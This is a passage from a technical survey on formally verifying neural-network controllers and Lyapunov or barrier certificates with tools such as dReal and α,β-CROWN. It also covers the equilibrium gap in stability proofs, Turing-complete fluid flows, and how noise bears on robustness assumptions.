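An exact solver would avoid false alarms, but nobody knows an algorithm that decides every question about such networks. Since tanh v = 1 − 2/(e²ᵛ + 1), a statement about the network can be written as a statement about real numbers with exponentials. *Verisig* (2018) uses this argument for the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), another common activation function, to show that if Schanuel's conjecture is true, an algorithm can decide which outputs a network can produce from given inputs. The result does not cover the car's motion, which also involves a sine.

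*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) shows that, for certain smooth activation functions, an algorithm for verifying networks exists if and only if one exists for real arithmetic with exponentials. Whether the latter exists is Tarski's open problem. If a tolerance is allowed, deciding which outputs a network can reach becomes NP-complete, like the δ-decisions of Gao and colleagues.

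Many networks instead use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others unchanged. Once we know which neurons output 0, the network's output is an affine function of its input. One pass through the network is therefore a piecewise-affine function with finitely many pieces, and we can use linear programming to answer linear questions about it exactly. If each output becomes the next input, we are iterating a piecewise-affine map, and exact reachability is undecidable for such maps in general.

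### Bounding the network with straight lines

Newer verifiers enclose each activation function between two straight lines. For v between 0 and 1, for example, tanh v lies above 0.76v and below 0.79v + 0.07. Combining these lines layer by layer gives linear upper and lower bounds for the whole network on a small region of states. A linear function on a box or triangle takes its smallest value at a corner, so the final check is easy. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the region so that it can use closer lines on each part. The two tanh lines above are up to 0.1 apart, but each half of the interval has a pair less than 0.03 apart.

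*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends linear bound propagation to the gradient of a network, which appears in the barrier condition when the barrier is itself a network. The paper compares the extended method with dReal on identical tanh networks.

| Benchmark | Neurons in each hidden layer | Bound propagation | dReal |
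|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 64, 64 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| Barrier 3 | 64, 64 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| Barrier 4 | 64, 64 | 25.4 s | timed out |
| Darboux | 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | timed out |

Where both methods finished, bound propagation was more than 300 times faster, partly because it can process many regions at once on a graphics processor. It still needed 36 minutes and three million regions for a cart that balances a pole.

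These figures are consistent with the steering result for 1,000 neurons, because there the network was the controller, had one hidden layer and appeared in the formula without its gradient, while the barrier was a simple quadratic. The form of the barrier also affects how long the check takes. On the Darboux benchmark, dReal needed only 0.04 seconds to check the barrier of Peruffo and colleagues, a network of three ten-neuron layers with polynomial activation functions.

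α,β-CROWN is a general verifier that also uses linear bounds and splitting. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to use it for control problems. In their barrier condition, the safe states are those where a function h is at least 0. Every state in a box must satisfy

h < 0  or  ḣ + αh ≥ 0,

for some positive number α. While the system is safe, h may fall, but only at a rate of at most αh, so it cannot drop below 0. The program first searches for a counterexample, then computes bounds for the whole box, and finally splits the box into tens of thousands of pieces that it processes in parallel.

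Li and colleagues call the splitting stage a "complete verifier", although it reports "unknown" if it runs out of time. Even with unlimited time, it needs a margin between the function's smallest value on the box and 0. If that value is positive, splitting the box into small enough pieces will prove that the function is positive everywhere. If it is negative, the function is negative on a whole small region, which the search should eventually find. But if it is exactly 0, the splitting may never end. dReal would still stop in that case, because δ allows it to answer "delta-sat".

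A tolerance can also weaken what the verifier proves. In one of the tutorial's stability examples, a quantity that should be negative only has to be below 10⁻⁶, so a "verified" result allows a small violation. The 10⁻⁶ in the steering queries instead makes the requirement stricter.

Li and colleagues say that α,β-CROWN handles many of dReal's problems "in a much more scalable fashion", and they offer an interface that runs existing dReal scripts. But α,β-CROWN can fail on small networks. *Hyperlyve* (2026) compares it, on networks that serve as Lyapunov functions, with a method that divides the state space along hyperplanes. On a network with 80 neurons, α,β-CROWN neither proved nor disproved anything in two hours, while the hyperplane method verified the network in about 25 minutes.

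### Exact conditions for ReLU barriers

A barrier made of ReLU neurons has no gradient where two of its linear pieces meet, so the usual condition on its rate of change does not apply there. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) proves an exact condition for such barriers. Suppose the safe region is where the barrier h is at least 0, and h = w·x + b on each linear piece that the region's border crosses, with w and b depending on the piece. Trajectories that start in the region stay in it if and only if, on every such piece, w·f(x) ≥ 0 at all border points, where f(x) is the system's velocity at x. The theorem requires h to be 0 only on the border, which excludes pieces with w = 0. The non-strict inequality is therefore enough here, although it failed for x³.

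For example, h = 1 − |x| − |y| is a small ReLU network, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its safe region is a diamond. On the upper right edge, w = (−1, −1). If the system moves straight towards the origin, with velocity (−x, −y), then w·f = x + y = 1 and the condition holds. If it rotates clockwise, with velocity (y, −x), then w·f = x − y. This is negative on the upper half of the edge, so trajectories leave the diamond there.

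The program finds one point on the border by bisection, then moves from piece to piece until it has covered the whole border, which the method assumes is connected. For polynomial motion, an exact solver such as Z3 can decide the condition on each piece, so the method is complete without any margin. If the motion contains sines or exponentials, Ren and colleagues use dReal, and a "delta-sat" answer does not settle whether the condition holds. They can still disprove a barrier by finding a border point where w·f is clearly negative.

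They settled all 24 of their test cases, while an earlier exact method could verify only five of them. The running time grew steeply with the dimension. A barrier with 32 neurons took 4 seconds in two dimensions, but one with only 20 neurons took five and a half hours in six dimensions.

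## Neural Lyapunov functions and the gap at the equilibrium

The steering certificate proves that the car never strays far from its path, but not that it returns to the path. A Lyapunov function can prove that it returns, and dReal can check a neural network that serves as one. But the conditions on a Lyapunov function have no margin at the equilibrium, where the system should settle, so many checks leave out a small ball around it. Convergence to the equilibrium then needs a separate proof.

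We place the equilibrium at 0. It is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay close and converge to it. A function V proves this if V(0) = 0 and, at every other state in some region around 0, V is positive and V̇ is negative. If the sublevel set of states with V ≤ c lies inside that region, every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it and converges to 0. Such a set is a region of attraction. The domain of attraction consists of all states whose trajectories converge to 0.

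### Learning a controller together with its proof

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, train V, a tanh network with two layers, at the same time as a controller u. Their loss, the Lyapunov risk, is V(0)² plus the average over sampled states of

max(0, −V) + max(0, V̇).

A state with V = −0.1 and V̇ = 0.3 adds 0.4 to the sum, while a state that meets both conditions adds nothing. Gradient descent adjusts V and u together, because the controller u affects V̇. V starts with random parameters, but the controller starts as a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard design based on a linear approximation of the motion, because a good controller is hard to learn from random starting values. The learned controllers are almost always linear as well, so the neural network here serves as the certificate rather than the controller. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021),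 which trains neural controllers as well as certificates, describes the earlier results as linear controllers for simple nonlinear systems.

As in the steering example, training alternates with a dReal search for violations until the search returns "unsat". Here a violation is a state at distance r or more from 0 where V ≤ 0 or V̇ ≥ 0.

Chang and colleagues tested four systems. Their table gives no unit for the times, but presumably they are in seconds.

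| System | State variables | Learning time | dReal time | Radius r of the excluded ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Vehicle following a circle | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ducted fan (a hovering aircraft) | 6 | 1,455 | 51 | 0.1 |
| Two-link balancing robot | 4 | 6,000 | 458 | 0.1 |

The original table lists the squares of these radii, 0.04 and 0.01, which makes the balls look smaller than they are.

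For the pendulum, V meets the conditions everywhere between the ball and a circle of radius 6. A trajectory can leave the disc while V decreases, so the disc need not be a region of attraction, and only sublevel sets that fit inside it count. An extra term in the loss controls how fast V grows with distance and can enlarge these sets. Chang and colleagues report regions 300% to 600% larger than those of LQR. They also compare the pendulum result with a sum-of-squares (SOS) polynomial, the usual choice before neural networks, whose region is an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2. They report that this polynomial passed dReal's check, but also that many trajectories escape from its region. These reports cannot both be true for the same controller and region.

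For the fan and the robot, they "numerically relaxed" the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal. An "unsat" answer for the relaxed conditions does not prove that the exact conditions hold.

### Why no positive δ works at 0

Take the system ẋ = −x and the function V = x². Then V̇ = 2xẋ = −2x², which is negative everywhere except at 0, so V is a Lyapunov function. To check the decrease, we ask dReal for a state with −2x² ≥ 0. The weakened condition is −2x² ≥ −δ, which holds whenever

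|x| ≤ √(δ/2).

With δ = 0.001, this interval extends about 0.022 on either side of 0, and the solver may report any state in it as a violation. A smaller δ shrinks the interval but never removes it, and making it ten times narrower requires a δ a hundred times smaller. Rescaling V has the same effect as changing δ, and adding the condition x ≠ 0 has no effect once that condition is weakened.

We therefore have to leave out a ball with a radius of at least 0.022. In practice the radius has to be larger, because dReal also checks that V is positive, and the weakened violation x² ≤ δ holds up to |x| = 0.032. If we write the exclusion as a condition, x² ≥ r², the weakening turns it into x² ≥ r² − δ, which admits points slightly inside the ball. To guarantee "unsat" we then need r² > 2δ, or a radius of about 0.045.

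Chang and colleagues used δ = 0.01 and a radius of 0.5 during training, then rechecked the results with the smaller balls in the table. With δ = 0.01 and a radius of 0.1, the weakened exclusion would be x² ≥ 0, which excludes nothing. They recommend a δ much smaller than r². The result for the two-link robot depends entirely on the second check, because its domain has radius 0.5 and the ball used in training covers all of it except the border.

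Other verifiers have the same difficulty. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) notes that both sides of such inequalities vanish at the equilibrium, so solvers like dReal and neural-network verifiers may report points arbitrarily close to it as potential counterexamples. Gao and colleagues define a δ-complete Lyapunov test that returns "success" or "δ-fail", where "δ-fail" means that the conditions fail under δ-perturbations for every choice of parameters. If the conditions cover the equilibrium, "δ-fail" is always a correct answer, because V̇ is 0 there for every V.

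The gap also reflects a real lack of robustness. If a constant perturbation changes the system to ẋ = −x + ε, the state settles at ε instead of 0. Convergence to exactly 0 therefore fails for every ε > 0, although the state still ends up close to 0 when ε is small.

### What a proof outside the ball shows

Suppose dReal has confirmed the conditions between the ball and the edge of the domain. We choose a level c₁ for which the set V ≤ c₁ contains the ball, and a larger level c₂ for which the set V ≤ c₂ lies inside the domain. Between the two levels, V decreases at a rate of at least m > 0. Every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ therefore reaches the inner set within time (c₂ − c₁)/m and stays there.

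For ẋ = −x with a ball of radius 0.1, we can take c₁ = 0.01 and c₂ = 1. The minimum rate is 0.02, so the time bound is 49.5. The actual time from 1 to 0.1 is only about 2.3.

There may be no sublevel set of V that contains the ball and fits inside the domain. If V = x² + 100y² and the ball has radius 0.1, the smallest sublevel set that contains the ball is V ≤ 1, which extends to x = ±1. In a domain of radius 0.8, the largest sublevel set that fits is V ≤ 0.64. A trajectory could then enter the ball near the x-axis, drift upwards inside it, come out where V is almost 1, and leave the domain. Chang and colleagues state that the ball does not affect regions of attraction outside it, but this is true only of sublevel sets that contain the whole ball.

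Even with suitable levels, the outer proof does not show that trajectories converge to 0. Consider

ẋ = 0.0025x − x³.

With V = x², V̇ = 2x²(0.0025 − x²), which is negative whenever |x| > 0.05. A check that excludes a ball of radius 0.1 around 0 therefore succeeds for small enough δ. But the equilibrium at 0 is unstable, and every trajectory that starts elsewhere converges to 0.05 or −0.05. A two-dimensional system that passes the same kind of check could circle inside the ball forever.

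Chang and colleagues describe the states in the ball as physically insignificant disturbances, but for their pendulum a radius of 0.2 allows a tilt of about 11°, and for the vehicle 0.1 is a tenth of the radius of the circle it follows. The pendulum's ball covers only about 0.1% of the checked disc, but a good controller brings the system close to the equilibrium and keeps it there, so it may spend most of its time in the region the proof leaves out.

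### A local proof by linearisation

In the first example, we could remove the difficulty by hand by dividing V̇ = −2x² by x², which leaves −2, a value well below zero even at x = 0. *LyZNet* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) does something similar for systems with several variables. This Python tool uses dReal for its checks, and its local proof has four steps.

1. Write the motion as ẋ = Ax + g(x), where the matrix A contains the derivatives at 0 and g is the remainder, which shrinks faster than x.
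2. Choose a matrix Q, for example the identity, and solve PA + AᵀP = −Q for P. If all eigenvalues of A have negative real parts, V = xᵀPx is positive away from 0, and under the linear part alone it decreases at the rate xᵀQx.
3. The remainder adds 2xᵀPg(x) to V̇. V still decreases if this term is at most q‖x‖², where q is slightly less than the smallest eigenvalue of Q. Both sides are 0 at the equilibrium, so dReal would report a false counterexample here.
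4. Replace this condition with a stronger one. By the mean value theorem, the derivatives of g between 0 and x limit the size of g(x). If Dg is the matrix of these derivatives, it is enough that 2‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ q throughout the sublevel set.

The factor ‖x‖² cancels. At the equilibrium, the left side of the new condition is 0 and the right side is q, so the margin is largest at the point where the original condition had none.

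For example, let ẋ = −x + x². Here A = −1 and g(x) = x², and with Q = 2 we get P = 1 and V = x². The derivative of g is 2x, so with q = 1.9 the new condition is 4|x| ≤ 1.9. dReal can confirm this for |x| ≤ 0.47, which proves that every trajectory that starts in this interval converges to 0 itself.

A second check covers |x| between 0.4 and 0.9, where V decreases at a rate of at least 0.16, so dReal with δ = 0.001 must return "unsat" when we search for a violation. Every trajectory that starts with |x| ≤ 0.9 therefore reaches |x| ≤ 0.4, where the local proof applies. The true domain of attraction contains all x below 1.

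The outer proof can use a different function W, such as a neural network. dReal then has to confirm that

- W decreases at some positive minimum rate wherever c₁ ≤ W ≤ c₂
- every state with W ≤ c₁ lies in the region of the local proof
- the set W ≤ c₂ does not touch the border of the domain.

None of these conditions concerns the slope of W at the equilibrium, so it does not matter if the network is slightly wrong there.

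The method requires all eigenvalues of the system's linear part to have negative real parts. The system ẋ = −x³ is asymptotically stable, but its linear part is 0, so linearisation cannot prove its stability. The equilibrium must also be exactly at 0. If a neural controller outputs 0.001 there instead of 0, the system generally settles somewhere else.

An exact solver is another remedy. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2025), in *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models*, use dReal and Z3 in their tool Fossil 2.0. They have to remove a very small region around the origin only when they use dReal. Z3 can handle only polynomials, so the system and V must be polynomial.

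### Regions and run times

Besides closing the gap, LyZNet trains W to reach almost to the edge of the domain of attraction. It uses Zubov's equation, whose solution rises from 0 at the equilibrium to 1 at that edge. To produce training data, the program integrates ‖x‖² along simulated trajectories and applies tanh to a multiple of the result. For ẋ = −x + x² and a start x between 0 and 1, the integral is −x − ln(1 − x). It grows without limit as x approaches 1, so the tanh approaches 1 there. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) analyses how well networks approximate the solution of Zubov's equation.

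The table shows how much of the domain of attraction Liu and colleagues could verify with networks of two 30-neuron layers, compared with SOS polynomials of degree six.

| System | Neural network | SOS polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed Van der Pol oscillator, μ = 1 | 94.8% | 94.1% |
| Reversed Van der Pol oscillator, μ = 3 | 85.2% | 70.9% |
| Two-machine power system | 82.3% | 18.5% |

Training took about 500 seconds on a 2020 laptop, and verification took between 200 and 2,000 seconds. The advantage is largest for the power system, whose equations are not polynomial, so the SOS method had to use a Taylor approximation of them.

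Neural networks are not always necessary. For an inverted pendulum with a linear controller, LyZNet's local check succeeded for all states within a millisecond. This proves convergence to the equilibrium from every state, using a quadratic V and without excluding a ball around the equilibrium. It is possible because the only nonlinear term is a sine, whose derivative never exceeds 1 in absolute value.

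High-dimensional systems remain difficult to verify. For a system with ten variables, each between −4 and 4, the local check took 4.3 seconds. With a range of −10 to 10, it had not finished after 12 hours. Treating the system as five connected pairs of variables reduced the time to about two seconds. Liu and colleagues could also verify neural networks for this system if the networks were simple, but the resulting regions were smaller than those of the quadratic functions.

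Fossil 2.0 uses much smaller networks. On four stability benchmarks with two or three variables, its average times ranged from 0.2 to 2.2 seconds, and it succeeded in all ten runs of each. It succeeded in only half the runs on another benchmark, which required a region of attraction around a disconnected set of starting states. Liu and colleagues report that the region Fossil 2.0 verified for the Van der Pol oscillator was smaller than the one they obtained from a quadratic function.

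### The excluded ball in recent work

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 prove convergence to the equilibrium itself. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) builds the network so that it is 0 at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. It proves that the network's value decreases along trajectories near the equilibrium by bounding how far the network deviates from a simpler, already certified function, and it uses dReal or α,β-CROWN to check the surrounding shell. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) also proves the decrease near the origin analytically, then checks the rest numerically.

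*Verifiable Error Bounds* uses second derivatives instead. In the example ẋ = −x + x², V̇ and its slope are 0 at the equilibrium, and its second derivative is −4 + 12x. This is negative for all x below 1/3, so V̇ is negative there except at 0. At the equilibrium, the second derivative is −4, which again leaves a wide margin.

*Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) extends the linearisation proof to systems with random noise. In its model, the noise fades to zero at the equilibrium; otherwise, the state could not come to rest there.

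Other papers still leave out the ball, and they differ in how clearly they limit their claims. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) states that the check can support practical stability, meaning that trajectories end up in a small neighbourhood, but does not establish asymptotic stability. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) excludes the ball in its definition of the verified region and gives avoiding numerical underflow as the reason. Edwards and colleagues call the exclusion "common practice", citing Chang and colleagues. They add that earlier work has studied the resulting weaker property as "ε-stability", where ε is not the noise level used here.

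Chang and colleagues explicitly exclude a ball around the equilibrium in the formula they give to dReal, but they write in their abstract, without qualification, that the system is "provably stable" once the search finds no counterexample. Their definition of asymptotic stability requires convergence to the equilibrium, which the check does not prove.

Li and colleagues draw a similar conclusion without proving it in their α,β-CROWN tutorial. For continuous time, they exclude an inner sublevel set and state a theorem that trajectories enter this set in finite time. They then say that, because the inner set is small in practice, this "essentially proves" that the outer set lies in the region of attraction, which they define by convergence to the equilibrium. But the system ẋ = 0.0025x − x³ meets the theorem's conditions for a suitable inner set, and almost none of its trajectories converge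 to 0.

The tutorial's discrete-time example keeps the equilibrium in the domain and uses a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so the next value of V only has to be below 0.9V + 10⁻⁶. As long as a trajectory stays in the checked box, V must fall towards 10⁻⁵, where the tolerance cancels the 10% decrease, but it need not fall further. If V is the squared distance from the equilibrium, the check proves that such a trajectory eventually comes within about 0.003 of it.

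## Whether physical systems satisfy the robustness assumption

Many of the algorithms described so far are certain to stop only on robust inputs, and no general test can determine in advance whether an input is robust. The usual justification for assuming robustness is that noise affects every real system, so a design that is safe only without noise is unsafe anyway. Research on fluids and on noisy computation supports this argument as far as undecidability is concerned. The argument is a weaker reason to trust an engineering model, because the theorems require only some positive tolerance, which may be far smaller than the disturbances in a real machine.

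### From disturbances to robustness

Gao and colleagues use this argument to defend δ-decisions, and Asarin and Collins credit Fränzle with the related view that noise leads to a sort of "practical decidability". In full, the argument has four steps:

1. Disturbances that the model leaves out act on every physical system.
2. If a model is safe but not robustly safe, arbitrarily small disturbances can make it unsafe.
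3. The disturbances in the real system can therefore make it unsafe too.
4. An algorithm that runs forever on such a model fails only on a design that we should reject anyway.

The third step follows from the first two only if real disturbances can act where the definition of robustness allows them, push in the harmful direction and last long enough. For example, no disturbance can create water in a pair of closed tanks, and a device whose clocks drift by one part in a million may be switched off long before the drift matters. The fourth step also has a practical weakness, because while an algorithm is still running, its user cannot tell whether the design is fragile or the computation is slow.

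### A fluid that simulates a Turing machine

One way to test the argument is to find a physical law that permits undecidable behaviour and see how noise affects it. The Euler equations, which describe an incompressible fluid without viscosity (internal friction), permit such behaviour. In *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020) constructed a steady flow, meaning the velocity at each point never changes, in which the path of a single particle simulates a universal Turing machine.

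Cardona and colleagues first write the machine's state and tape as a sequence of 0s and 1s. They turn this sequence into the coordinates of a point on a disc by replacing each 0 with the base-3 digit 0 and each 1 with the digit 2. One step of the machine moves finitely many blocks of the disc. If the machine is reversible, meaning that no two configurations lead to the same next one, the moved blocks do not overlap, and the step can be extended to a smooth, area-preserving map of the whole disc. They then send the fluid round a ring-shaped tube so that every particle leaving the disc returns to it at the point given by the map. The particle that starts at the encoded point enters a certain open region if and only if the machine halts, so no algorithm can decide in general whether a particle will ever enter that region.

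The fluid fills a three-dimensional sphere, a finite space without edges, rather than ordinary space, and Cardona and colleagues choose the geometry inside the tube so that the flow satisfies the equations. The code also requires digits too fine to have meaning in real water. If the disc is a metre across, the 22nd base-3 digit changes a particle's position by at most 2/3²² metres, or about 0.06 nanometres, which is less than the width of a water molecule.

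*Towards a Fluid computer* (Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2024) also describes a version in ordinary three-dimensional space, but that flow has infinite energy. It represents a configuration by a small interval around 1/(2^q 3^r 5^s), where q is the machine's state and r and s encode the two halves of the tape. For q = 1 and r = s = 10, the interval is about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ wide. Since the widths have no positive lower limit, the simulation tolerates only errors that shrink quickly with distance from the origin.

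Researchers disagree about whether these flows compute. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) classifies them as having a kind of Turing completeness without emulating Turing machines in its formal sense. In the 2020 construction, the particle's starting point depends on the output we want to test for, so one run can only confirm that output.

### Viscosity and noise

Viscosity slows the flow down. If the fluid starts at M times the speed of the ideal flow and has viscosity ν, its velocity at time t is Me^(−νt) times the ideal velocity. Each particle follows its old path but only gets as far as the ideal flow would carry it in time

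M/ν.

With M = 1 and ν = 0.01, this is 100 time units. If every circuit of the tube takes at least one unit, the machine completes at most 100 steps, and we can calculate directly whether it halts in that time. A higher initial speed or a lower viscosity allows more steps, but the number is always finite.

In 2024, Cardona and colleagues listed as an open problem whether a steady viscous flow on a finite space could simulate a universal machine. Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025) constructed such a flow in *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*. The viscosity term in the equations is exactly zero for this flow, so the simulation works at any viscosity. Again, they have to adapt the geometry of the space, generally by a large amount.

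This flow is no more robust than the earlier ones. Dyhr and colleagues point out that viscosity does not affect its fragility under perturbations. Viscosity is a known term in the equations, and a designer can choose a flow that avoids its effect, but nobody knows the noise in advance. On a bounded space, no robust system can simulate a universal machine, since reachability in robust systems is decidable.

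Other constructions are just as special. The construction for time-dependent flows in *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (2021) needs a space of up to about 10³⁵ dimensions. *The computational capacity of the Logistic family* (2026) describes genuinely dynamical universality in the maps x → rx(1 − x) as a "zero-measure phenomenon", meaning that a randomly chosen parameter r would almost surely not produce it.

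These results make it plausible that undecidability needs either infinite precision or unlimited space. They do not show that ordinary machines are robust, because a system can lack robustness without simulating anything, for example a thermostat that starts exactly at its temperature limit.

### How much a noisy system can remember

Noise limits computing power because it makes nearby states indistinguishable. Maass and Orponen's *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* shows that even tiny amounts of random noise therefore reduce many analog models, such as neural networks with continuous values, to finite automata.

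Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, can be more destructive. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), analog networks with Gaussian noise on a bounded domain cannot even recognise every language that a finite automaton can. For instance, to recognise the words that begin with a 1, a network must store one bit until the word ends, and the noise eventually erases it.

Braverman, Grigo and Rojas study how a system behaves on average in the long run in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (2012). They use the weather as an example. Forecasters may not know whether it will rain on Wednesday, but they can give a fairly accurate distribution of temperatures for 1 September next year. Chaos prevents only the first kind of prediction. If a system simulates a Turing machine, the second kind can be impossible too, even if we know the system's initial state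 exactly.

Noise removes this obstacle. Suppose that after each step of a computable map on a bounded domain, the state moves to a random point within ε of the exact result. Braverman and colleagues prove that, for almost every ε, an algorithm can compute all the basic long-run distributions to any precision. With Gaussian noise and some further conditions, the calculation is also fast at scales below the noise level, because the noise smooths out fine detail.

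They conjecture that non-computable behaviour is never robust in a finite-dimensional system. The conjecture also needs a bounded domain. Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2019), in *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems*, acknowledge a finite-dimensional system that computes robustly on an unbounded domain, and they attribute this exception to the system's infinite memory.

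Here, a system's memory is the largest amount of information that its state can carry from one time step to the next. If the state is a point in an interval of length 1, noise of size ε limits the memory to about log₂(1/ε) bits. For example, a position on a one-metre rail, with a millimetre of noise, stores about 10 bits. The space-bounded Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a physical system with s bits of memory can solve only problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory polynomial in s, even if the system runs forever.

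The thesis is a postulate about physics, but Braverman and colleagues prove a version of it for maps with Gaussian noise. *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (2015) proves a matching lower bound on the memory needed. The thesis is consistent with Blanc and Bournez's result that precision corresponds to memory. It also implies that constructions with non-computable long-term behaviour must be delicate, which Braverman and colleagues believe is true "to the point of making them physically implausible".

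Braverman and colleagues argue that a continuous-time model cannot avoid this limit by performing its steps in ever shorter intervals, because quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a logical operation.

Even if the thesis is true, prediction may be impractical. A system with 100 coordinates of 10 bits each has about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ distinguishable states, far too many to list.

### Noise without an upper limit

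Worst-case noise within a ball of radius ε describes many real disturbances poorly. Suppose the errors of a distance sensor follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mm, so no finite ε bounds them all. If the sensor takes 100 independent readings a second, an error above 5 mm occurs about every five hours, and one above 6 mm about every two months.

Assuming worst-case noise can also be too pessimistic. If 1,000 errors of 1 mm all point the same way, they add up to a metre. If each is independently equally likely to be positive or negative, they partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of only about 3 cm. The errors don't cancel like this when they have a common cause, such as a badly mounted sensor.

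We can still use a worst-case proof if we account for the probability that the noise exceeds its bound. A one-hour run of the sensor has 360,000 readings, and the chance that any error exceeds 6 mm is at most about 0.07%. A proof of safety for errors up to 7 mm leaves a risk from this sensor of about one in a million per hour, provided the bell curve is accurate that far from its centre. Such a proof cannot guarantee safety forever, because unbounded noise will eventually exceed any fixed bound.

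### A margin smaller than the errors

A model can be robustly safe even if the machine it describes is not. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² once its sensor shows a distance of 25.1 cm. Without disturbances it needs 25 cm to stop, so it stops 1 mm from the wall. The model is robustly safe because any error that shifts the stopping point by less than 1 mm is harmless. But if the sensor overestimates the distance by 1 cm, the robot brakes 1 cm too late and hits the wall.

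The theorems about limit reachability let ε shrink to zero, while the errors of a given sensor have a fixed size. We therefore have to ask about reachability at that fixed noise level, for example by running a single grid search there. The difficulty of linear systems at a critical noise level matters little here, because engineers rarely know the noise level to within a billionth and can usually raise the assumed value by that much.

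### Digital controllers

A digital controller does not accumulate small errors the way an analog device does. Suppose a logic gate represents 0 as 0 volts and 1 as 1 volt, and reads anything below 0.3 volts as 0 and anything above 0.7 volts as 1. An error of 0.1 volts then has no effect on the gate's output, so the next gate receives a clean signal. A digital counter can count to a billion without drifting, but if we model the count as a real number with noise at every step, it may drift by a whole unit.

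Treating everything as noisy can thus raise false alarms about software. A model can avoid these by keeping the digital state exact and applying noise only to physical quantities, as in Fränzle's model, where noise never changes the mode of a hybrid automaton. A controller with finite memory adds only finitely many modes, so the theorems about robust hybrid systems still apply. But the number of modes can be enormous, since one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

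Hardware faults need separate treatment. Asarin and Collins mention that cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, which matters particularly on spacecraft. Such flips are rare, but a single one can change a 16-bit number by 32,768, so neither ε nor δ describes the error well. Engineers reduce the risk by storing several copies of the data, and they calculate the probability that the copies fail together.

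### Limits met with equality

Engineers choose parameters deliberately, and their choices can make a trajectory touch a limit exactly, which randomly chosen parameters would almost never do. For example, a requirement may state that the pressure in a tank never exceeds 3 bar, and the designer may set the relief valve to open at exactly 3 bar. A robot arm may sweep just far enough to touch a switch. Exact contact also occurs in proofs, at the boundary of a loop invariant or at the equilibrium of a Lyapunov function.

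How we should handle an equality depends on where it comes from. The valve has no real margin, so the designer should lower its setting to 2.9 bar if the pressure sensor can be wrong by 0.05 bar. For the switch, we can model both contact and no contact and require both to be safe. Equalities that come from the proof method need an exact argument, because changing the machine would not remove them.

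The physical argument therefore fails for some ordinary models, such as the cart whose safety proof has no margin at the start of a round. Rejecting such a design because a solver returns "delta-sat" would be a mistake.

### What the model leaves out

The difference between a model and the real system can be much larger than δ, and robustness to δ does not protect against an error of that size. A car that brakes from 30 m/s at 8 m/s² stops after 56.25 metres. Loosening the deceleration equation by δ = 0.01 adds about 7 cm. On a wet road, the car may brake at only 5 m/s² and need 90 metres.

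We can include the wet road by allowing any deceleration between 5 and 8 m/s². For less obvious errors, we can compare the model's predictions with measurements and allow a disturbance at least as large as the biggest discrepancy. But if 1,000 independent test readings all lie within 1 cm of the prediction, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of readings differ from it by more than 1 cm. At 100 readings a second, that could mean one such error every few seconds.

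No choice of ε or δ covers a phenomenon nobody thought of. This objection has no complete answer, and it applies equally to exact and approximate proofs.

### Justifying a choice of δ

These objections suggest using δ only for the solver's numerical error and describing physical disturbances separately. For the robot, we first list the disturbances in physical units.

| Disturbance | Range | Largest effect on the stopping point |
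|---|---|---|
| Sensor error, e | −1 to 1 cm | 1 cm |
| Delay before the brakes act, τ | 0 to 0.05 s | 5 cm |
| Deceleration, a | 1.8 to 2.2 m/s² | 2.8 cm |

Next, we put each disturbance into the formula where it acts. If the robot brakes when the sensor shows D metres, its final distance from the wall is

g = D + e − τ − 1/(2a),

because it travels at 1 m/s during the delay. With D = 0.35, the smallest possible g is about 1.2 cm. We ask dReal for values of e, τ and a within their ranges that make g ≤ 0. The weakening changes this condition to g ≤ δ. With δ = 0.0001, or a tenth of a millimetre, the solver must answer "unsat". With δ = 0.02, it could raise a false alarm.

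An "unsat" answer is exact, so the safety claim does not depend on δ, and we only have to justify the ranges, using data sheets, measurements or physical laws. Once we have scaled the equations so that the same δ suits all of them, a reasonable starting value is about a hundredth of the smallest disturbance. We can lower δ if the answer is "delta-sat".

If a disturbance can change at every step, each step needs its own variable. For a constant error, such as a sensor mounted 1 cm too far forward, one variable for the whole run is enough. Using a separate variable for each step would allow disturbances that cannot occur and might cause false alarms.

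We can also enlarge one range at a time until the answer is no longer "unsat". For the robot, the sensor error can grow to about 2.2 cm before a collision becomes possible. This margin is more informative than δ because an engineer can compare it with the sensor's data sheet and check it while the robot is in use.

### The rounding of a neural network

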